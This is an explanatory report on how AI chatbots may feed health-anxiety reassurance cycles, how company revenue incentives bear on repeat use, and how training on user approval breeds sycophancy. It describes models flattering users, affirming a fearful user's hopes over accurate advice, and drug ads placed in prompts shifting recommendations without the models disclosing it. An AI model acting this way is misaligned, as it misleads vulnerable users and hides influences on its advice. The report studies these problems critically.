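Researchers have studied the online version of this cycle for years under the name *cyberchondria*. *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety* defines it as excessive or repeated searching for health information that comes with increased distress or health anxiety and continues despite its harm. Up to 80% of adults look up health topics online, according to *Health-Related Internet Use and Cyberchondria in Adolescents*, and ordinary searching can improve their understanding of health. No current classification of mental disorders includes cyberchondria as a diagnosis, and researchers have not agreed on a definition, according to *Diagnosis and therapeutic challenges in the exploration of cyberchondria* (Vasiliu and Ciobanu, 2025).

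People with more health anxiety tend to score higher on cyberchondria, with a correlation of 0.63 across studies. The link is strong, but part of it follows from the definition, since searching only counts as cyberchondria if the searcher is distressed. The correlation also can't show whether searching makes people anxious or anxious people search more. *Cyberchondria in Older Adults and Its Relationship With Cognitive Fusion* describes a vicious circle in which checking brings temporary relief but sustains the anxiety, which leads to more checking.

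Searching can also frighten people directly. The review *eHealth literacy in emergency care* cites one study in which 39.9% of participants became anxious or worried while searching, and another in which about 70% often or always felt anxious afterwards. In a third study, anxiety was lower among people who did not search, or who used a version of Google that directed them to physician-approved information. So the content of the results seems to matter, and a chatbot that puts the likely explanation first could frighten people less than a page of links about tumours. But if negative reinforcement drives the cycle, a more soothing answer would also make people more likely to ask again.

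### What a chatbot changes

Other sources of reassurance have limits. If the woman asks her sister about the lump, her sister may hesitate, and by the fourth time she will probably say they have already discussed it. Seeing a doctor requires an appointment, and the doctor may notice that the repeated questions have become the problem. She can use a search engine as often as she likes, but the pages it finds are written for a general reader, so she has to work out which parts apply to her.

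A chatbot removes most of these limits. It answers within seconds at any hour, refers to her lump and her cold, and keeps answering however often she asks. She can also rephrase the question until an answer addresses her exact doubt. Zaboski and colleagues compare this with an experiment on herring gull chicks, which peck harder at an oversized painted beak than at a parent's real one. They suggest that a chatbot may similarly provide an exaggerated form of reassurance, more certain and better fitted to the fear than anything a relative could offer.

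A chatbot that gives reassurance can be compared to family members who answer a patient's ritual questions or help her avoid what frightens her, which clinicians call *accommodation*. Symptoms often get worse when families do this, and treatment tends to work less well. But relatives can refuse, or a therapist can teach them to respond differently. A chatbot does not reliably detect that its reassurance may be part of the disorder, and one trained to be agreeable may go along with the fear.

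All of this is still theory. Zaboski and colleagues say that no study has tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what patients learn in exposure treatment. They also accept that a model that hedges should do less harm, because it supplies less certainty, and chatbots often hedge about health. But a hedge can also lead someone to seek more reassurance, as the word "usually" did at 9:20. *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* also finds no direct evidence that generative AI causes cyberchondria, but it notes that a model can give different answers to identical questions. Someone who asks twice to be sure may then have to reconcile two answers.

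Zaboski and colleagues propose testing the theory directly by prompting patients throughout the day to record each time they sought reassurance and from whom, then matching episodes by topic and initial distress. If the theory is right, the urge to ask should return sooner after a chatbot's answer than after a person's.

### What studies of anxious users have found

The most detailed account of this cycle with a chatbot is a case report, *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026). It describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-20s with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She asked ChatGPT whether her emails sounded aggressive, whether a new partner was losing interest and whether a graduate school would accept her. When it reassured her, she asked, "Are you just saying that?" She used it several times a day while applying to graduate schools or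 going through a breakup, but could go days without it when her life was more settled. She kept asking it to predict her admissions results even though the predictions made her more distressed.

Few of Hailey's questions were about health, but the pattern matches what research on health anxiety would predict, including the link to uncertainty. Armstrong notes that friends would have tired of the questions or seen that answering them was making things worse, whereas with ChatGPT "there was no stopping point". The report can't show that ChatGPT made Hailey worse, because it relies on her own account and her clinician's observations, without standard measures, and she had often sought reassurance from other people before she used AI.

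In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic, 30% of whom had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Anxiety disorders were more common among these users (22%) than among the other patients (14%), even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and other diagnoses. Reassurance seeking could explain the difference, but so could practical uses, such as looking for breathing exercises during a panic attack, which some patients described.

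A hundred of the users also wrote about their experiences, and nine mentioned bodily worries. When anxious, one asked what enlarged lymph nodes feel like and "Could it be cancer?" Only one person described compulsive use, writing that they gave in more and more and did not stop. That suggests compulsive use is uncommon even among psychotherapy patients, though people may not recognise it or may not want to report it.

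Patients with somatoform disorders, which cause distressing physical symptoms, were less likely to have used a chatbot, which seems to count against the theory. But adjusting for age shrank the difference somewhat, and the rest could have been due to chance. The survey also covered only mental health, and someone who believes she has lymphoma would not describe her question as a mental health question. Only three patients in the clinic had a diagnosis of hypochondriacal disorder, so the survey provides almost no evidence about severe health anxiety.

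One of its results fits negative reinforcement rather well. Of the patients who had turned to a chatbot in a personal crisis, 68% found it unhelpful. Among patients who used one at least weekly, 65 of the 97 who had tried it in a crisis said the same. People may keep using a chatbot that doesn't help in a crisis if it brings brief relief at other times. Or they may find it useful for other things, such as planning the day.

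*Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* combines trials of chatbots built to deliver therapy exercises. These chatbots reduced anxiety by 0.28 standard deviations compared with groups that received no active alternative, and by 0.18 compared with groups that did. So talking to a chatbot does not necessarily make anxious people worse. But a therapy chatbot may teach someone to tolerate a worry, while a general chatbot answers it. None of these studies randomly assigned people with health anxiety or OCD to use a general chatbot and measured how often they asked for reassurance afterwards.

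### Habit and attachment

People can also return out of habit, even when they are not anxious. A habit forms when someone repeats an act in the same situation until the situation alone prompts it. Hailey first used ChatGPT because her boss recommended it for customer emails, and two years later she found herself reaching for it without thinking. In health, the prompt might be the sleep score that a watch shows each morning. Someone may start with a sensible question about a bad night and eventually ask about the score even when they have no reason to.

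*Emotional attachment* means the person values the contact as well as the answers. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* suggests that chatbots may particularly appeal to people who are uncomfortable in social situations, because chatbots are available on demand, do not directly judge the user and let the user set the pace. Seven of the hundred patients who wrote about their experiences in the German survey used a chatbot to make up for a lack of social contact. Someone who is ill and alone might tell a chatbot about her symptoms every evening and barely read the medical part of the reply.

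The three motives should lead to different reactions when the chatbot is unavailable. Someone who uses it out of habit would be irritated for a day or two, someone who relies on it for reassurance would be frightened and look for reassurance elsewhere, and someone attached to it would miss it. In practice the motives mix. Hailey sometimes asked for summaries of long texts because she was "feeling lazy", then began to feel less capable of reading them without help, and that anxiety gave her another reason to continue.

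### Epistemic rabbit holes

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. They sorted cases into three types. In *escapist roleplay* (125 cases), people became absorbed in fictional worlds. In *pseudosocial companionship* (86), they became attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner. People in an *epistemic rabbit hole* (13) compulsively asked open-ended questions, so much that it harmed their wellbeing or their other tasks. Shen and colleagues trace all three types to the "AI Genie" phenomenon, their term for the experience of getting exactly what one wants with very little effort.

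The third type is closest to asking about health, though none of Shen and colleagues' examples of it concerns an illness. These users described endless questions that felt productive, and one felt anxious at the thought of going back to Google. Of the nine who reported symptoms, six said that chatbot use interfered with other parts of their lives. One had tried to stop, but the desire to look things up got in the way. Curiosity seems to have mattered more than fear. Someone who has just been diagnosed may feel both, and read about rare complications late into the night.

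Thirteen cases are too few to establish a type or estimate how common it is. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked", so they found people who already saw themselves that way, and nobody checked their accounts. Shen and colleagues cite critics of the idea of chatbot addiction, who argue that there is too little evidence of negative consequences or impaired functioning. Some of the people in these posts clearly were suffering, which partly answers the objection, but the posts don't show that addiction is the best explanation. A person who asks about cancer forty times a night may have health anxiety, and treating her as addicted to a product would overlook the fear that drives her questions.

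People addicted to a drug often need larger doses over time, but these users mostly did not report needing more hours with the chatbot. Instead, they used it for more kinds of things. If the same happens with health, total time could be a poor early warning sign. A better one might be that someone who once asked only about her tablets now also asks about each meal, each twinge and whether to keep an appointment.

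### A month of ChatGPT

The largest experiment on dependence comes from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot format and a kind of conversation. The chatbot used text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. Participants discussed a set personal topic each day, a set non-personal topic each day, or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress when separated from it) and problematic use, meaning excessive or compulsive use with harmful consequences.

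Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, but the heaviest user averaged nearly 28 minutes. Those who spent more time on it were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers allowed for their starting scores. Most scores were low, however. After the first week, emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

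Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the link between heavier use and loneliness doesn't show that ChatGPT makes people lonely. Suppose someone's relationship ends in the second week. She feels lonelier, sees fewer people and talks to the chatbot more. Adjusting for how lonely she was on the first day can't remove the effect of a breakup that came later. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, acknowledges that the design cannot establish causation for the length of use. To do so, researchers would have to ask a random half of heavy users to cut down. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year may explain why participants on average became slightly less lonely and less sociable.

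Even differences between the randomly assigned formats are hard to interpret. After adjustment for time spent, people who used either voice had slightly lower dependence scores than people who used text. But the format affected how long people talked, which was 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Zaboski and colleagues warn that in therapy trials, adjusting for something the treatment changes removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. If a voice increases dependence by keeping people talking, this comparison would leave out that increase.

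The result most relevant to health questions is that, among people who used the chatbot heavily, dependence rose more steeply with time in the group given non-personal topics than in the group free to choose. Participants who trusted the chatbot more also ended up more dependent. Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving rather than for comfort, and may lose confidence in their own decisions. In the survey by Milton and colleagues, users who called themselves dependent described something similar. However, the non-personal topics were subjects such as budgeting and history, and people worried about their own symptoms may behave differently.

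The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed how people used ChatGPT outside the trial. It included 4,076 survey responses, 1,743 of them from "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day. Power users were slightly more likely than randomly chosen voice users to see ChatGPT as a friend and to be upset by changes to its voice or personality, but only a minority of either group considered it a friend. People chose whether to answer a pop-up invitation, so the results may not represent users in general.

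Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 power users for up to three months, using software to detect emotional cues in their conversations, such as seeking support or expressing affection. These cues stayed rare or declined for most users and rose for only a small group, which is some evidence against the idea that heavy use usually leads to deeper attachment. But the software did not count repeated health questions, so it would have picked up little from someone who calmly asked about the same mole every night.

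### Which comes first, distress or dependence?

Surveys regularly find that people who depend more on chatbots are also more anxious. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* reports this link and notes that anxiety may lead students to use chatbots more, rather than the reverse. To establish which comes first, researchers have to measure dependence and anxiety at least twice and see which one predicts a later change in the other.

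Some evidence suggests that distress comes before heavy chatbot use. Diel and colleagues cite survey research linking unsupervised chatbot use by people with mental health problems to later problematic use. Hailey's anxiety and self-doubt also came before her use of ChatGPT. If this order is typical, heavy use is often a sign of distress, and taking the chatbot away would not relieve it.

A therapy case offers weak evidence in the other direction. *Googling and health anxiety in older age* describes a patient, Evie, who began to google her symptoms less during cognitive behavioural therapy. Her health anxiety fell in a similar pattern about two or three sessions later. This would be expected if googling had helped to sustain the anxiety. But the therapy was working on both at once, and the estimate of the timing is based partly on looking at a graph of a single patient.

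Evidence that distress comes first would not rule out harm from chatbots, because the reassurance cycle also begins with anxiety. The theory holds that reassurance prolongs an existing fear, and a questionnaire about general distress every few months could easily miss this effect. The woman with the lump might have been just as anxious last year, but without the chatbot she might have forgotten about her neck by ten o'clock.

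### When asking often is sensible

People with a long-term illness keep having new questions because symptoms change, medicines interact and test results arrive between appointments. Those who can't get an appointment have even more reason to ask a chatbot, including many people with OCD, who often don't receive timely or adequate care. In the German clinic, patients who had never had psychotherapy were about as likely to use a chatbot (27%) as those currently in treatment (32%), so people seem to use chatbots alongside care as well as in place of it.

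Some users report that asking AI about symptoms makes them calmer and better prepared. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 people in China who had done this, then surveyed 546. Interviewees said the AI helped them judge how serious a problem was and prepare questions for the doctor. In the survey, people who rated the AI's explanations more highly also reported judging their symptoms more sensibly and worrying less about minor ones.

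These are people's own impressions, and feeling calmer after an answer is also the first half of the reassurance cycle. The survey included only people who had seen a health professional in the past six months, so it left out those who had used AI and then avoided care altogether. Still, most people who ask probably do feel better and move on, and a theory based on patients with OCD can lead us to mistake ordinary curiosity for a symptom.

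Zaboski and colleagues try to avoid this mistake by leaving hours of use out of their ratings. Even among patients with OCD and related disorders, they expect the most common kind of user to be someone who may use AI a lot but gives nothing up for it. To tell helpful use from reassurance seeking, they would ask how the person knew when to stop. A woman with diabetes who asks about every meal stops when she has decided what to eat, whereas the woman with the lump stops when she feels calm and has to ask again when the calm wears off.

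## What do companies gain when people return with health questions?

The woman with diabetes who asks about every meal and the woman who keeps asking about the lump in her neck both use a chatbot every day, and companies generally want daily users. A company may therefore have a reason to encourage dependence, depending on what it gets paid for and whether anyone there checks why people come back.

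Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which is losing money quickly. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company ended November with annualised revenue (a full-year projection based on current subscriptions and recent use) of $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and 20% less than it had hoped for. Its operating loss in the previous quarter was $13.5 billion. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, 2026) gives an adjusted loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI responded to the revenue news by saying its advertising business is "scaling rapidly", and it also pointed to advertising in its reply to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut*.

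In 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling." NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links his change of mind to internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. By October, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns on ChatGPT, which was reaching more than 1.2 billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Annual revenue of $50 billion comes to about $42 for each of those people, but the average member of the public brings in less because businesses pay part of it.

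### What each kind of income rewards

A subscriber on a flat fee pays the same whether she asks five questions a month or five hundred, and every answer uses computing power that the company must pay for. The company needs her to renew. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI argues that this need for renewals aligns its goals with hers, because people who find ChatGPT helpful will "subscribe for the long haul". That gives the company an incentive to be accurate, at least where she can tell whether an answer is accurate.

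Companies that sell subscriptions also gain from frequent use, because heavy use of the free version leads people towards the paid one. OpenAI's FAQ *Ads in ChatGPT* says that free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages. When they reach the limit, they may see a banner inviting them to upgrade or turn the ads back on. Someone asking about a lump for the tenth time in an evening is much more likely to see that banner than someone who asked once.

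Advertising rewards frequent use more directly. Ads appear below replies on the free plan and on Go, which cost $8 a month when OpenAI announced the ads. Advertisers bid for the space, so every suitable conversation is another chance to sell an ad, which earns the same whether or not the answer above it is right. OpenAI doesn't allow ads in personal health conversations, so a question about a lump earns no ad revenue by itself. But a woman who opens the app every morning to ask about her sleep may stay to ask for a recipe, and OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) uses recipes as its example of a topic that could bring up ads for meal kits.

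Connected medical records are valuable to companies because they make it harder for users to leave. Someone who has linked her hospital records and her watch, then spent two years describing her symptoms, would have to rebuild much of this with a rival. Economists call this a *switching cost*. The records may well improve the answers, but they also let the company fall somewhat behind a competitor without losing her. Her past conversations may tie her to the product more than the records do, since she could probably link the records again elsewhere. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* also warns about privacy, because these products build up health data over long periods outside the protections that cover clinical care.

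A company can earn referral fees when its advice leads to a purchase, such as an appointment, a test or a medicine. These fees don't depend on frequent return, so a user who asks once and books a scan earns the company more than one who asks every day and buys nothing. The fee is the same whether or not the scan is needed. ChatGPT's agent, which carries out tasks on websites for the user, can book a doctor's appointment, though OpenAI mentions no fee for this. The closest OpenAI has come to referral income from health is selling ads to hospitals and other health businesses.

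### What a return rate can't show

OpenAI says it doesn't optimise ChatGPT for time spent. In its 2025 post, it wrote that it cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also wrote that it watches whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation. They report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT, which some researchers there thought was beside the point. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure, and it counted in favour of an update that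 OpenAI withdrew within days because it flattered users.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

The memo doesn't contradict OpenAI's public statements, since a person can return every day and stay for two minutes. It also doesn't show that OpenAI wanted anyone to become dependent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. If half of them used it on an average day, which works out to 3.5 days a week per user, the targeted 5% increase would mean 20 million more people a day. OpenAI could reach that by attracting 40 million new weekly users with the same habits, or by bringing each existing user back for one extra day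 about every six weeks.

People who ask chatbots about health could do so much more often. OpenAI has reported that over 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to an editorial reposted in HIFA's *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026). OpenAI has also given a figure of 40 million people a day. If both figures count the same kind of question, the average person who asks about health does so on only about 1.2 days a week (40 million × 7 ÷ 230 million).

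More frequent visits could be good or bad for the people making them. The table shows one invented week for three users.

| User | Days active | Messages | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman with diabetes | 7 | 21 | She asked about 21 different meals and adjusted what she ate. |
| Woman with a lump | 7 | 21 | She asked the same two questions in different words. |
| Man with a rash | 1 | 2 | He got the right answer, bought a cream and recovered. |

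The two women count as equal successes by daily return rate, and the man counts as a user the product failed to keep. Counting messages doesn't help either.

Suppose OpenAI runs an A/B test, in which random groups of users get different versions. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 behave like the woman with diabetes, 50 like the woman with the lump and 850 like the man. With the old version, they are active for a combined 1,900 days over the week, an average of about 271 people a day. The new version points out when it has already answered a question and suggests waiting until morning. The 50 anxious users return on two days instead of seven, and nobody else changes. The total drops to 1,650 days, or about 236 people a day.

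The better version has lost 13% of its daily users, so a team trying to gain 5% would be tempted to reject it. The team couldn't be sure from this number alone that the new version was better. Daily use would fall by about the same amount if 36 of the 100 people with diabetes had stopped using it because its answers about food had got worse.

OpenAI could analyse conversations to find out how often people return with the same health question. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it has already used a sample of conversations to estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 1.2 million of 800 million users. Repeated questions about the same lump are probably easier to detect than emotional attachment.

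### How ChatGPT's ad rules changed

OpenAI kept ads away from health altogether when it began testing them in the United States. The changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* shows that the company has changed the rules several times since.

| 2026 | Rule on health |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Ads cannot appear near health, mental health or politics. |
| April | OpenAI stops blocking ads from all medical advice by default, but still bars them from sensitive conversations. |
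| July | OpenAI clarifies which health businesses may advertise, and in which countries. |
| 20 November | OpenAI adds detail on where ads may appear. |

OpenAI has updated its February announcement three times without correcting the original wording, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out in August. Someone who reads only that announcement would still think ads never appear near health topics.

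OpenAI's current policy bars ads from conversations about a sensitive health condition that affects the user, a relative or a close friend, when a specific person is in serious mental distress, and when the user shows an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. A passing reference to one of these subjects doesn't necessarily rule out an ad. Health businesses in the United States can apply for case-by-case approval if they sell, for example, dietary supplements, health insurance, medical tests, wearable devices or hospital care. The list includes "disease awareness campaigns" but not prescription drugs. Outside the United States, OpenAI generally prohibits healthcare ads.

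Under these rules, a question about the best knee brace for running could probably carry an ad, while a message about a knee that has been swollen since an operation should not. The rules are harder to apply when someone asks how long swelling lasts after knee surgery without saying whose knee it is. The Oxford trial found that people often leave out such details, and the ad system can only use what they type. In January, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubted that a chatbot could reliably identify the sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

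SE Ranking, a company that sells ad tracking, analysed 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. Search Engine Journal reported that by July ChatGPT was showing ads on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in an earlier test of Google's AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of its search engine. The test doesn't measure how well the ban works, because these were commercial queries rather than descriptions of someone's illness, and ads on them didn't necessarily break any rule. SE Ranking didn't publish the prompts, so it's impossible to check how many came close to describing an illness. It also used different queries for Google, so the tenfold gap is only a rough comparison.

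On 24 November, WebMD Ignite, a healthcare marketing business, announced a service developed with OpenAI to help American health systems, which are groups of hospitals and clinics, buy ads in ChatGPT. Pennic (2026), in *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems*, reports that the first campaign promotes cardiology at a leading academic medical centre. WebMD Ignite plans campaigns around the departments a hospital wants to grow, and tests different messages, locations and kinds of conversation. OpenAI alone decides who may advertise and where the ads appear, and personal health discussions remain off limits.

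The hospital therefore can't advertise below a man's account of his chest pain, but it may be able to advertise below a general question about cholesterol that he asked an hour earlier. Such an ad could be useful to him, but OpenAI can now earn money directly from some health questions, which its February rules did not allow.

If he leaves personalisation on, OpenAI may also use his past chats and memory to choose his ads. It promises never to pass health information to advertisers, but that doesn't rule out a conversation about an illness influencing which ads he sees later.

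### When a drug ad reaches the model

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers because they run on separate systems from the chat model. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that the ad system uses its own language model to infer what a person wants from several messages, so the conversation does influence the ads. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) contrasts ads that do not change the answer with "generative" ads, in which the model writes its answer using the sponsor's information as well as the user's question.

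An experiment published in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026 shows why the separation matters. Researchers led by the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 cases written by physicians. They sometimes placed a real, clearly labelled drug ad immediately before the case. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% of the time with it, a difference of about one reply in eight.

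The ad's effect varied widely by company, according to Jeannot (2026), *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude*, a physician's summary in French. With the ad, all three of Google's Gemini models chose the advertised drug more than 20 percentage points more often, and OpenAI's models chose it 3 to 18 points more often. The ad had no clear effect on Anthropic's three most advanced Claude models. In the most extreme cases, two models went from never choosing dapagliflozin for a patient with heart failure to always choosing it when the ad was present. The researchers tested versions from February 2026, and all three companies have since released newer models, so this ranking may be out of date.

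A reader would have had trouble noticing the ad's influence, because only 29.9% of replies mentioned the ad when the models explained their choices in their own words. Replies that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's claims, versus 19.4% for other replies. The choices usually remained medically reasonable, because the ad mostly moved the models from one suitable drug to another. It did not clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. A patient who asked her doctor for the advertised drug might pay more for it, but the experiment gives little reason to think it would harm her.

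The experiment doesn't show that ChatGPT's ads change its medical advice. The researchers put the ad in the prompt, where the model had to read it. ChatGPT displays its ads below the reply, and by default the model can't see them. OpenAI's list of permitted health ads also doesn't include prescription drugs.

However, OpenAI does share an ad with the model when a user taps "Ask ChatGPT" on it to ask questions about it. Later chats can also refer to that conversation if the user has the setting for this turned on. OpenAI says advertisers don't influence these replies. But most of the models in the experiment favoured the drug even though the ads only described it and didn't tell the model to recommend it. It would be fairly simple to test whether the same thing happens after someone taps the button.

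Marketing can also affect a model without ads. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a *Nature Health* study in which five leading models strongly favoured familiar drug brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, their choices substantially increased spending on medicines. The models may have learned this preference from online text, which mentions famous brands more often. Separating the ad system from the chat model would not correct a preference learned this way.

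### How other companies compare

Google depends on advertising far more than OpenAI does, and it already sells ads in its AI search results, though few have appeared beside health questions. *Pharma in Google AI Mode*, by the ad-tracking firm Adthena, reports that ads appeared in 0.38% of Google's AI results for healthcare queries in the second quarter of 2026. In August, Adthena collected 50,000 ads from AI Mode in the United States and found none from a major drug manufacturer. It did find ads for Medicare plan comparisons, appointment booking and over-the-counter brands next to health-related questions.

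*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) cites Meta's October 2025 announcement that it would use AI to improve the recommendations in its apps. If conversations with its AI help Meta choose what to show people elsewhere, they can make money for the company without an ad beside the answer. Amazon is better placed to earn from referrals because it bought One Medical, a chain of doctors' clinics, in 2023 and also runs an online pharmacy, so it could profit when advice leads to an appointment or a prescription. Microsoft's Copilot Health invites people to connect their records, which could make it harder for them to switch to a competitor, the same advantage OpenAI could have.

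Anthropic probably has the least to gain from members of the public who return every day, because it is strongest in selling to businesses, a market Landymore says it dominates. Business customers can also test accuracy before they buy, which few patients can do.

These comparisons show what each company could gain, but there is little evidence that any of them has steered health advice for profit. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, a review from October 2026, found only two studies that looked for commercial influence in health advice to consumers, and neither showed systematic steering. One study outside health found that models ranked AI products connected to their own developer about 0.2 positions higher than benchmark scores justified. Two health studies are too few to rule out a similarly small effect in health advice.

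### What mistakes cost a company

Companies also lose money and trust when their advice goes wrong. *Pharmaceutical Market Europe* (2026) reports that Google removed some AI summaries from health searches after experts in a *Guardian* investigation called them dangerous. By November 2025, OpenAI was facing five wrongful death lawsuits. A subscriber who catches a serious mistake can cancel, and a company that hopes to hold people's medical records for years needs their trust.

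OpenAI has sometimes put safety ahead of use, and in 2025 it accepted lower engagement for about two months before trying to win it back. In August it replaced its main model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that it was colder. In October, in the same message that linked to the growth target, Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. That month Altman announced that ChatGPT could again behave more like a friend, saying the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues".

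OpenAI's ad rules also support the view that it cares about trust, since they keep ads away from personal health conversations, where ads would presumably sell well. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. It gave no figures, and people's trust could stay high even if the advice got worse, because they rarely find out when it was wrong.

The main weakness in the argument that competition will make chatbots accurate is that users may not notice most wrong answers. Suppose they notice one in ten. If a company halves its error rate from 10% to 5%, users will notice, on average, one fewer mistake per 200 answers. Someone who asks one health question a month would take almost 17 years to ask 200. Until then, she might have no reason to prefer the better chatbot unless she had read a journalist's or researcher's comparison of the two.

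Lawsuits punish serious harm that someone can trace to the chatbot, so they encourage more caution about some kinds of advice than others. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed conversations between patients and an AI. When the AI discussed antibiotics, it recommended them without any warning 7.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for diagnostic tests. It usually brought up tests or treatment itself. The study describes this pattern as consistent with developers' incentives. There is also a medical explanation, since a blood test is usually less risky than an antibiotic. But a needless test still costs the patient money and can lead to more tests, while the developer is unlikely to be sued over it. In the United States, the company that sells the test may now be able to advertise in ChatGPT.

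## How do training and product design encourage reliance?

A company that wants people to return can encourage dependence without planning to, by training its model partly on what users like and adding features that make the next question easier to ask. Both practices can be good for users, but they can also lead people to rely on advice more than its accuracy justifies.

### How a model learns to agree

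Once a language model can answer questions, developers usually improve it with *reinforcement learning*, in which they score its replies and adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the *reward signals* the company uses to score ChatGPT's replies. These cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's rules for the model's behaviour, and whether users like it. Which replies the model learns to give depends on how much weight OpenAI gives each signal.

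A toy case with two signals, accuracy and approval, shows why the weights matter. Suppose a man whose chest has felt tight for a week asks, "It's just stress, right?" A cautious reply explains that stress can cause this but that he should have his heart checked. It scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval. An agreeable reply tells him that it does sound like stress and suggests breathing exercises. It scores 0.6 for accuracy and 0.95 for approval. If approval has weight *w* and accuracy has weight 1 − *w*, the total scores are:

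cautious reply: 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*

agreeable reply: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.95*w* = 0.6 + 0.35*w*

The two replies score the same when *w* is 0.4, and the agreeable reply scores higher at any higher weight. At 0.41 the difference is less than 0.01, but training repeats comparisons like this over many prompts, so even a small difference can change how the model usually replies.

A company can cross this line without deciding to care less about accuracy. Suppose it starts with *w* at 0.3, where the cautious reply scores higher. It then adds users' thumbs-up ratings as a third signal with a quarter of the total weight, and shrinks the other two in proportion. The weight on accuracy falls from 0.7 to 0.525. If each reply's thumbs-up score is the same as its approval score, the agreeable reply now scores 0.77 and the cautious one 0.71.

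The outcome also depends on who judges accuracy. Members of the public are poor at spotting wrong health advice, and graders without medical training may be too. If these graders gave the agreeable reply 0.8 for accuracy instead of 0.6, it would score higher overall than the other reply at any approval weight above about 0.18.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

Something much like the third-signal example happened at OpenAI in April 2025, when it was updating GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI wanted to combine several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, improved memory and fresher data. One of the changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

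Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose the final version. Engineers created many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the replies from one version, which staff called HH, and that it brought more of them back each day.

Experienced OpenAI staff then gave HH what the company calls a "vibe check", in which they talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could have settled the question, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI gave HH's good test results more weight than the unease of some testers.

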